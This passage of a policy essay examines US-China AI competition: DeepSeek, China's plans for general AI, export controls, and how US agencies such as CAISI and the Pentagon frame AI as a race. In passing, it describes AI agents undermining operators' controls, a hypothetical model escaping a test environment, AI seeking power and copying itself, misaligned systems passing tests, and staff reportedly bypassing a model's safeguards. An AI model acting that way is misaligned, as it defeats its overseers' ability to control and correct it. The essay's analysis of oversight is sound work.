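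### One event, three policies

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, used R1 to argue for deregulation. On the day of the market fall, he wrote that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's 2023 order because the order had "hamstrung" American companies. Amodei argued for tighter export controls, reasoning that if DeepSeek could do so much with limited chips, it would do far more with unlimited ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which supported Amodei's argument. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted looser controls. He told investors in May 2025 that America wins when models like DeepSeek's run best on American hardware, an argument that mattered again in the disputes over selling H20 and H200 chips to China.

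The case for deregulation has held up worst. Biden's order required companies to report on models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-5 took fewer. Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, and American companies have not widened their lead since. Epoch also estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, which is within the range of most estimates for 2026. Companies may also have feared stricter rules to come, so this evidence is not conclusive. But Chinese companies also face rules, and Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety testing.

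The evidence on export controls is mixed. V3 was a poor test of them because DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls and could sell to China until October 2023. Chinese models then gained ground in cyber skills despite the stricter rules. According to the Business Times, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea thinks this progress raises questions about the controls' usefulness, partly because Chinese researchers have become good at using domestic chips.

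But by November 2026, after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting out chips in Asian data centres, Zhipu had reportedly delayed its releases. Tom's Hardware also reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips. Both sides of the debate over export controls can cite these reports. Chinese companies would not have rented Nvidia chips abroad if domestic ones had been as good, but losing access gives them more reason to improve the domestic ones. The controls seem to slow Chinese laboratories without stopping them.

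### How much did Chinese companies copy?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek turned much smaller open models into good reasoners by training them on 800,000 samples produced with R1's help. The method can save a company much of the cost of discovering how to get such results.

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it later told the Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning. When *Nature* published their paper on R1 that September, DeepSeek's researchers denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that V3's training data came from the web and could have contained text written by other models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with its models.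 It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek.

The accusers are competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect the Chinese companies' training data. Even if the accusations are true, it is hard to tell how much of a model's ability came from copying. V3 and R1 also contained original engineering that DeepSeek published and others could study. The House Homeland Security Committee went further in November 2026, concluding that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models.

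If the committee is right, speeding up would be a poor way for America to increase its lead, because each new American model would also help Chinese companies follow. Those companies could stay close for years without being able to overtake. America would then be less likely to fall behind, but any dangerous abilities its companies create would be more likely to reach everyone soon. Better defences against copying would help with both problems, but the committee's recommendations begin with building an American alternative to the Chinese open-weight models.

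### How much of the framing the gap can justify

An accurate assessment of China's AI capability justifies naming China the main competitor, watching its laboratories and protecting American models from theft. It also justifies some urgency, because Chinese companies have tended to match American advances within a year. Unlike the missile gap that American politicians feared in the late 1950s, the AI gap can be checked by independent researchers, who can download the models.

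The value of a lead depends on whether a few months could become a decisive strategic advantage, and the size of the gap doesn't measure that. Hazards are no less important when a rival is close. UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to repair their systems before similar tools become available without safeguards. Epoch AI gave an example in October, when GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so such attacks endanger Firefox users in every country.

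American officials have also used opposite assessments of DeepSeek to argue for competing with China. Trump treated the success of its R1 model as a reason to compete harder. Eight months later, Lutnick presented DeepSeek's weakness as proof of American dominance and a reason to continue. If officials were responding mainly to the size of the gap between the two countries, their aims should have changed when their estimate of it changed.

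Biden put leadership first in October 2024, two months before DeepSeek released V3. The Republican Party's July 2024 platform promised to repeal his 2023 AI order, and on 23 January 2025 Trump signed an order committing the government to "global AI dominance". R1 had come out three days earlier, but the market panic and the "wake-up call" speech did not come until four days after the order. The change of president therefore explains that month's change of language better than DeepSeek does, although the shock gave Trump's officials a vivid example for defending a policy they had already chosen.

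## Is China trying to reach superintelligence first?

Public evidence suggests that China is probably not trying to reach superintelligence first. Its government openly wants the country to lead the world in AI, but there is much less evidence that it is racing to build AGI, and hardly any that it seeks a decisive strategic advantage through superintelligence. American writers often treat these three aims as one, but they would lead a government to do different things. It could lead in AI by putting the technology into more factories, hospitals and phones than anyone else. To race to AGI, it would have to put general ability ahead of other uses of its money and chips, because the goal is to get there early. To seek a decisive strategic advantage, it would also have to plan to turn that ability into lasting power over every rival.

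### The wish to lead

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan a year. Two months before it was published, Google's AlphaGo program had beaten Ke Jie, the Chinese champion of the board game go. Herman, a writer at the Hudson Institute who takes a dark view of China's aims, treats that defeat as the turning point.

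In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called on China to "secure a competitive edge in AI", though Wong notes in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (2025) that he did not name the United States. In DigiChina's expert forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, up from six in the previous one. He finds the new plan strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, aim to speed up its development and spread, and favour open models despite the risks. The main difference is that American planners want to remove regulatory obstacles, while Chinese planners want the state to help supply chips, data and computing networks.

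Observers disagree about how urgent the Chinese plan sounds. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the world's 28 most capable language models. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina forum, considers it sharper and more security-driven than the last plan, which predated the American chip controls. The text partly supports both views. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the planners promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields such as integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software, but do not list AI among them. They seem more worried about depending on foreign suppliers than about who builds the most capable model.

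China's wish to lead in AI is therefore well documented, and China does compete to build a large AI ecosystem and influence standards, which are also goals of the American Action Plan.

### General AI in the plans

In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through the economy, science, public services and government. Its targets are more than 70% use of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet them with models well behind the best American ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

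In a passage on algorithms, the Five-Year Plan encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, then adds "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The blog post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* says the mention takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and suggests that the drafters may not have grasped what AGI would mean. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that the government's annual work report from the same month does not mention AGI. She infers that officials see AGI as a worthwhile long-term pursuit but not a pressing one.

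Costigan says this clause is as close as the plan comes to AGI, but another passage may come closer. In a box on brain science, alongside treatments for brain disease, the planners promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a stronger verb than "explore", but the promise has no date or budget, and brain science is only one of eight research fields in that part of the plan, which also covers nuclear fusion and polar exploration.

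Translation makes these passages harder to interpret. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean human-like general intelligence or AI with many uses, and a good chatbot already fits the second meaning. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong* AI and preventing its risks. Official interest therefore predates the 2026 plan, but outsiders cannot be sure which meaning the leaders intended.

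### Computing power and money

A government that wanted to win a race to AGI would probably gather its best chips in a few places and give them to a few teams. Transformer reports no concerted move by China to do this. But *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, describes a Chinese campaign to link hundreds of data centres into a shared "national cloud" by 2028.

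These accounts are compatible, because the pool has another purpose. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that it is meant to send work to underused data centres, so that scarce chips don't sit idle. Local governments had built many centres without checking whether anyone needed them. The pool helps a hospital or a small company that wants to run a model. It helps much less with training a frontier model, which needs thousands of chips exchanging data constantly and is difficult to spread across distant sites. The Five-Year Plan also calls for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". That matters more here, because a laboratory trying to build AGI by the American method would need such clusters.

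Chinese companies also have far less to spend. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Private American investors put $104 billion into AI start-ups in the first half of 2025, by the Journal's figures. These comparisons leave out some Chinese government support. More than a dozen local governments have offered researchers cheap computing power, and the state is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on an electricity grid that will serve data centres among many other users.

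Low spending is also poor evidence of low ambition, since American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. It does show that China is not currently investing in computing power on the scale that American companies consider necessary for AGI, so if China is racing, it must be counting on a cheaper way to get there.

### What the companies want

Several of China's best laboratories want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said so publicly, and Zhipu's leaders have expressed the same ambition. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. In September 2025 he told Alibaba's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence.

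So some Chinese companies do appear to be trying to reach superintelligence, but they have commercial reasons to say so, as American companies do. DeepSeek paid for most of its early work with money from Liang's hedge fund and received official attention mainly after it had succeeded. Charles Sun of Yale, also in the DigiChina forum, argues that the state makes it profitable for companies to follow its priorities rather than directing them to build particular models. The Ministry of Finance has proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage when agencies compare bids, and some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay half as much for power. These incentives reward companies for using Chinese hardware and winning customers, not for reaching AGI by a certain date.

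### The argument that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, makes the best-known case against the race story in "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He writes that the narrative that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, and means to turn it into lasting dominance, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the line with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that China is pursuing a plan to dominate through superintelligence, but he does not dispute that the two countries compete. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he also accepts that a leading country might one day be able to make its advantage permanent.

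In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke report that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and think current methods are probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. By contrast, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended in 2024 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

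Specialists on Chinese policy give a similar account. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants them to. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Britain gained a great deal from building steam engines early, but not permanent control over those who built them later.

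This argument has weaknesses. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the two are not independent sources. Both also rely heavily on what China has chosen to publish. The comparison with electricity may understate how much AI matters to Beijing. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati judges that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Rendall and colleagues state the conclusion more cautiously than Ó hÉigeartaigh does, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

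The argument undermines the commission's proposal and the belief among some Biden officials that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. It is a weaker objection to the position of Trump's advisers, several of whom doubt that AGI is near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The advisers want the world to run on American technology, so they can worry about Chinese competition without believing that China has a superintelligence project.

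### The case that China is racing

William Hannas, a former CIA official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that Western observers are looking for the wrong kind of project. He and his colleagues reviewed Chinese scientific papers for *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) and concluded that China's claim to be working towards AGI was genuine. Much of this research does not depend on making language models bigger. Some Chinese scientists study the brain for designs that computers could copy. Others think AGI must be embodied, meaning it must learn by acting in the physical world, as a robot does. In a later study, Hannas and his colleagues described a programme in Wuhan to spread embodied AI through industry and government as an alternative path to AGI.

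If Hannas is right, analysts can learn very little from China's shortage of giant data centres, because these approaches may need less computing power. The state does support them, and the Five-Year Plan promises a brain-inspired system. Zhu Songchun, who runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is sceptical of scaling up language models and believes AGI must be embodied. In 2023 he urged the government to give AGI the priority it once gave "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. But his request suggests that AGI did not have that priority at the time. Researching many approaches at once also looks more like hedging than racing, and none of these alternatives has yet produced a system as generally capable as the leading language models.

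The best evidence of race-like behaviour is official pressure on Chinese companies. In the spring of 2024, many still relied on Llama, a free model from the American company Meta. One leading Chinese company told the Wall Street Journal that ten government agencies had called in a single month to urge it to work on domestic models. After DeepSeek's success, Premier Li Qiang reportedly told officials that China finally had a model it could be proud of, and Xi told technology executives to concentrate on AI. The Journal also reports a fear in Beijing that falling behind would help the United States cut short China's return as a great power, which is a Chinese version of race framing. But the officials wanted Chinese models that could match American ones, and the Journal's report does not describe any order to reach AGI or superintelligence first.

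China has shown some signs of secrecy about AI. In early 2025, the Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that Beijing regards them as a strategic asset. Yet the leading Chinese companies still publish many of their methods and let anyone download their models, which would be odd if they were racing for permanent dominance. Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A classified programme could exist alongside the open models, but nobody has published good evidence of one.

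China's military ambitions are easier to establish. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the Five-Year Plan prioritises the army's shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, which uses AI, autonomous systems and networked information. American commanders have good reason to plan for this. Better drones and faster targeting could help China in a war over Taiwan, but they don't require AGI and would not give China power over every rival.

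Some analysts think the United States should race even if Beijing has no plan for superintelligence. Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, argues that China's safety culture is poor, that it is unlikely to cooperate seriously, and that the competition is already under way. He thinks two nearly equal powers would push each other towards lower standards, so America should extend its lead as far as it can. His argument depends on how seriously China takes the hazards rather than on its ultimate aims. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a working paper from the Hoover Institution, also treats the race between the superpowers as real, and calls both that race and the one between companies "barely controlled".

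### What Chinese officials write about hazards

Official Chinese documents have discussed loss of control more plainly than the American Action Plan, which never uses the phrase. In September 2024, a standards committee that works with China's internet regulator published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It warned that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles and warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But companies have no legal duty to follow the framework.

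The Five-Year Plan has more authority but is less specific. It calls for stronger security assessments and a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system" with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Like the American Action Plan, it also calls for research on interpreting models. But the passage promises to punish misuse of data, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, and does not mention loss of control.

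Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think China's steps on safety are meaningful. They point to work on a general AI law since 2023, and to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Drexel believes China's weak safety culture outweighs its regulations and is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk. He also thinks Beijing benefits when Washington dwells on danger, because some developing countries suspect safety rules will be used to hold them back.

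The word "safety" causes some of this disagreement. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, including the security of the Party's rule. Chinese regulators at one point required a company to prepare as many as 70,000 questions to show that its model gave safe answers, and many of the answers that worried them were political. A model can pass such a test and still help a criminal, and DeepSeek's models did badly when CAISI tested them with malicious requests.

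The enforcement record is more useful than the wording. Regulators imposed strict rules on generative AI in 2023, then simplified the approval process as American models improved and Chinese executives lobbied for relief. This suggests that officials will loosen some controls when they fear falling behind. But the concern is probably at least partly sincere, because the rules slowed Chinese companies and cost them money, and the ruling party, which works hard to control information, has its own reasons to fear a system that nobody can control.

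### Why public texts are weak evidence

A government racing in secret would have good reason to publish a restrained plan. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China is racing in secret. If a secretly racing government would publish a plan this restrained 75% of the time, and any other government 90% of the time, reading the plan should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 17%. The numbers are invented, but evidence that is likely under both explanations typically changes an estimate only slightly. Bold statements are also weak evidence, because a chief executive who promises superintelligence may be describing a plan or trying to attract investors.

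China's intentions can also change faster than its five-year plans. Beijing was cautious about AI in 2023, but in 2024 it pressed companies for results. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing because it comes to believe America already is.

Physical evidence is harder to fake. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points to evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress in the past, and proposes that intelligence staff track data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling, and the most important institutions and researchers. A lack of publications can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

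| | Position in 2026 | What would suggest a race to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Planners want to share idle chips and study very large clusters | The state builds such a cluster and reserves it for one or two laboratories |
| Official priorities | A clause on general AI in the Five-Year Plan, none in the annual work report | Leaders give AGI a deadline, a budget or a responsible agency |
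| Organisation | Companies compete with one another | The government merges their research teams |
| Openness | Leading companies release many of their models | They stop releasing models, and well-known researchers stop publishing |
| Safety rules | Companies must register algorithms and pass security assessments | The most advanced projects receive exemptions |

Some of these changes could have innocent causes. Alibaba might close its models to earn more from them, and Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan leaves the company free to do so. A very large cluster might serve millions of customers. But if the state built such a cluster and gave it to a single laboratory, and that laboratory's researchers then stopped publishing, the combination would be hard to explain as a programme for putting AI into factories.

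## Do the missions of security agencies explain the framing?

The missions of security agencies partly explain the race framing. They help explain why official threat reports concentrate on foreign adversaries and why some AI hazards get far more attention than others. They explain much less about why American policy puts leadership in AI first, because presidents and their appointees have changed some of those missions to suit that aim.

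### How missions affect what agencies report

Officials mostly report the dangers that fall within their agency's legal task, which for defence and intelligence agencies is mainly to deal with foreign adversaries. An analyst who has spent ten years on the Chinese armed forces will notice a new Chinese AI model sooner than a fault in an American one. She also has better sources on the Chinese model and readers waiting for her report. This routine can produce the race framing even if nobody has decided that hazards are unimportant.

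The political scientist Graham Allison gave the idea its best-known form in a 1969 article on the Cuban missile crisis and then in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). Most observers explained the crisis as if each government were one person choosing the best move, and Allison offered two alternatives. In his organisational model, a government is a collection of large organisations that act according to their routines. For example, Soviet troops shipped missiles to Cuba secretly, then built the launch sites in the layout they used at home, which American analysts recognised from the air. In his bureaucratic model, policy results from bargaining among officials whose stances depend heavily on the offices they hold.

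The bureaucratic model also predicts disputes over definitions. Nearly everyone at the Pentagon wants "trustworthy" AI, but an essay in War on the Rocks argues that the word's meaning depends on who defines it. Pentagon engineers would probably emphasise technical security, such as protecting a model's training data from sabotage.

### What counts as foreign intelligence

The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people, or about international terrorism. It also denies the CIA any police powers or internal security role. A 1981 presidential order, still in force with amendments, limits what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans and most companies incorporated in the United States.

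Suppose a model escapes from an American company's test environment and damages hospital computers. If Chinese agents had stolen and released it, several intelligence agencies would investigate. If the company's engineers had made a mistake, the damage would be the same, but no foreigner would be involved. The agencies would have had no clear reason to watch the company beforehand, and some legal reasons not to.

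But the law does not force them to ignore such dangers. In 2004 Congress defined "national intelligence" broadly enough to cover any matter bearing on national or homeland security. For years the Annual Threat Assessment discussed climate change and pandemics, which can do harm without an adversary. Gabbard's first edition, in March 2025, left out climate change. When Senator Angus King asked her why, she said the assessment focused on the most extreme and direct threats. The law had not changed, so her choice of priorities explains the omission better than the agencies' remit does.

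### Who owns which hazard

| Hazard | Who handles it in the US government | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Developers submit models voluntarily |
| Biological and chemical misuse | CAISI tests models | It cannot block a release |
| Military accidents | The Pentagon's own testing and AI offices | Both have lost staff |
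| Loss of control | No agency has the main responsibility | Official guidance is voluntary |

More agencies are responsible for cyberattacks than for any other AI risk. In the June 2026 order, the White House told the NSA, the Treasury and CISA to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills, while the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only consulted. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the order's voluntary scheme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this lets the NSA both set the standard and judge models against it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its errors. On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not publish the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework,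 keeps details under wraps*).

The NSA's mission also affects which models the government treats as dangerous. Under the order, a model qualifies only if it has advanced cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on making pathogens would not qualify.

Work on biological and chemical misuse falls largely to CAISI, which leads unclassified tests of model capabilities. With the company Scale AI, it developed 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. This result is useful to a government worried about weapons, but CAISI can't require developers to fix the problem.

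The Justice Department deals with people who use AI to break the law. In November 2026 it announced a task force to counter misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. All of these groups do wrong deliberately, so a company that loses control of its model despite taking reasonable care is not an obvious target for prosecutors.

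The best official treatment of loss of control is a set of ten voluntary practices from CAISI, the NSA and CISA. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that they cover AI agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. They apply even when no foreign adversary is involved, and two of the three agencies behind them have security missions. But the practices don't give any of the agencies the power to inspect a laboratory or halt a training run.

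### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The Department of War's AI strategy (2026) best supports the mission explanation. In the document, which he sent to the Pentagon's senior leaders on 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". He orders seven fast-moving projects, including one to develop AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and another to give leading American models to three million military and civilian staff.

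Most of his measures of progress concern adoption. The Pentagon's AI office must report each month on how quickly the seven projects put systems into use. A primary criterion for buying models becomes whether vendors can deliver their newest ones within 30 days of public release. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asks for measures of AI's effect on missions and says these and usage should largely decide future funding. But he doesn't ask for any measure of errors or accidents.

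His treatment of testing is harder to interpret. He wants to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation". "Blockers to" could mean obstacles that slow the testers, but "other policies" implies that testing is itself one of the policies that slow everyone else. His next steps support the second, harsher reading. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war".

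There are good reasons to want faster approval. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while leading models change every few months. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Barrier Removal Board, says the department has historically used too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, even though Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

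They object that the Pentagon removed barriers without building enough capacity to test the systems it let through. In May 2025 Hegseth had cut the staff of its independent weapons-testing office by about half, and the office later dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The seven projects then missed their July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations. In the latest public figures, from 2024, the Pentagon's targeting system, Maven, identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Yet Central Command used Maven with Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first day of its campaign against Iran. Maven may have improved a great deal since 2024, but outsiders can't check whether it has.

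### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

In his most quoted sentence, Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the objectives its makers or users intend. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, interprets the word this way. On that reading, Hegseth was prepared to use some systems that might pursue the wrong objective.

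Whether that is wise depends partly on whether the department would notice the failures. Hegseth expects quick failures to speed up learning, which makes sense for a system that is merely weak. But the CNAS paper points out that a misaligned system can pass its tests because the wrong objective happens to produce the right behavior in them. Making such a system more capable may make things worse. For example, if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, a better version will find more of them. Misalignment can also arise in training without any sabotage by an enemy.

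Hegseth may also have meant the disputed sentence in a more bureaucratic sense, that officials should not wait for every office and plan to agree before they act. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he calls his plan "aligned with" the AI Action Plan and requires that existing guidance "aligns with" his orders, and both times he means agreement between policies. The sentence before the disputed one is about cycle times and adoption rates, and the one after it is about the speed of deployment, which also fits this reading.

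A third possibility is that Hegseth meant a model's political values, since he objects to ideological "tuning" later in the memorandum, but this reading fits the surrounding sentences less well. He doesn't define the term, say how much imperfection is acceptable or name anyone to judge it. He also doesn't distinguish a chatbot that fills in travel forms from software that helps choose targets. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that he considered the technical problem and dismissed it, but it clearly shows a general preference for speed, whichever meaning he intended.

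The Pentagon's mission explains part of this preference, because commanders expect delays to get people killed in a war. But the department had the same mission in 2018, during Trump's first term, when its AI strategy made leading in "military ethics and AI safety" one of its main lines of effort. That strategy also warned about Chinese and Russian investment in military AI. The mission can therefore explain why both strategies focus on adversaries, but not why the later one puts so much less emphasis on testing.

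### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, after Biden's order on safe AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian laboratory whose work is measurement. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's job as understanding and defining the risks of AI and offering guidance on reducing them.

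On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models and write security guidelines. But Lutnick also told it to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them and report on the state of international competition. He wanted it to resist foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

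He also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A tester can show today that a model helps a novice with a dangerous chemical, but showing in advance that a future model will escape its operators' control is much harder. The phrase "such as" still allows work on other dangers, and CAISI did such work when it helped write the guidance on uncontrolled agents.

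Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, describes the renaming as a turn from long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, says the core mission continued under a new name. Much of the technical work did continue, as MacKenzie says, but the reasons for doing it changed in the way Carvao describes. Within four months, CAISI had published the DeepSeek evaluation that Lutnick used to advertise American dominance. CAISI was focusing on a foreign adversary because a cabinet secretary had told it to. This is a difficulty for the mission explanation, which treats missions as a cause of the framing, because here the framing changed the mission.

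Making an agency responsible for a hazard also achieves little without money and staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Officials hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the centre's findings, though others hope it will bring more attention and funding.

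### How well the explanation does

If missions determine what governments worry about, hazards should appear wherever an agency is assigned to deal with them, and they mostly do. Three powerful agencies deal with cyberattacks, which are also the subject of a presidential order. A small centre deals with chemical misuse, for which there is a new test. Loss of control is covered only by ten pieces of advice.

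But the framing also partly shapes the missions, because leaders assign agencies to handle hazards that already worry them. Mythos alarmed officials in April 2026, and in response Trump divided the testing work among the NSA, the Treasury and CISA in June.

The explanation is weaker for the government as a whole, because the United States also has many agencies that handle hazards without adversaries. Its highway safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards for manufacturers from any country. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the Department of Homeland Security must assess catastrophic risks, including accidents with new technology. Congress could have created a similar body with powers over AI developers, and the missions of the Pentagon and the CIA don't explain why it hasn't.

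Civilian and military departments also describe AI in similar terms, though they should sound different if each follows its own mission. The Justice Department's memorandum on its task force presents preventing misuse as a way to safeguard American leadership in AI, and Lutnick promises dominance in his statement. Hegseth begins his strategy by quoting Trump's order on "global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance". The simplest explanation is that all three departments answer to the same president.

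Stephen Krasner made this objection to Allison's theory in 1972. He argued that presidents choose the heads of agencies and decide whose advice to hear, so blaming the bureaucracy excuses presidents for their own choices. The June 2026 order supports him. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says Trump reportedly abandoned the May draft after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. If that is correct, a former adviser's objection shaped the order more than any agency's mission did.

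In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to run the Super Intelligence Force. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that this puts an intelligence chief in charge of discussions about domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). He is more likely to have shared the president's view than to have learned it from his agency, though the remark sounds like an intelligence official's view of AI. He had been director for only two months, after a career in corporate law, financial regulation and criminal prosecution.

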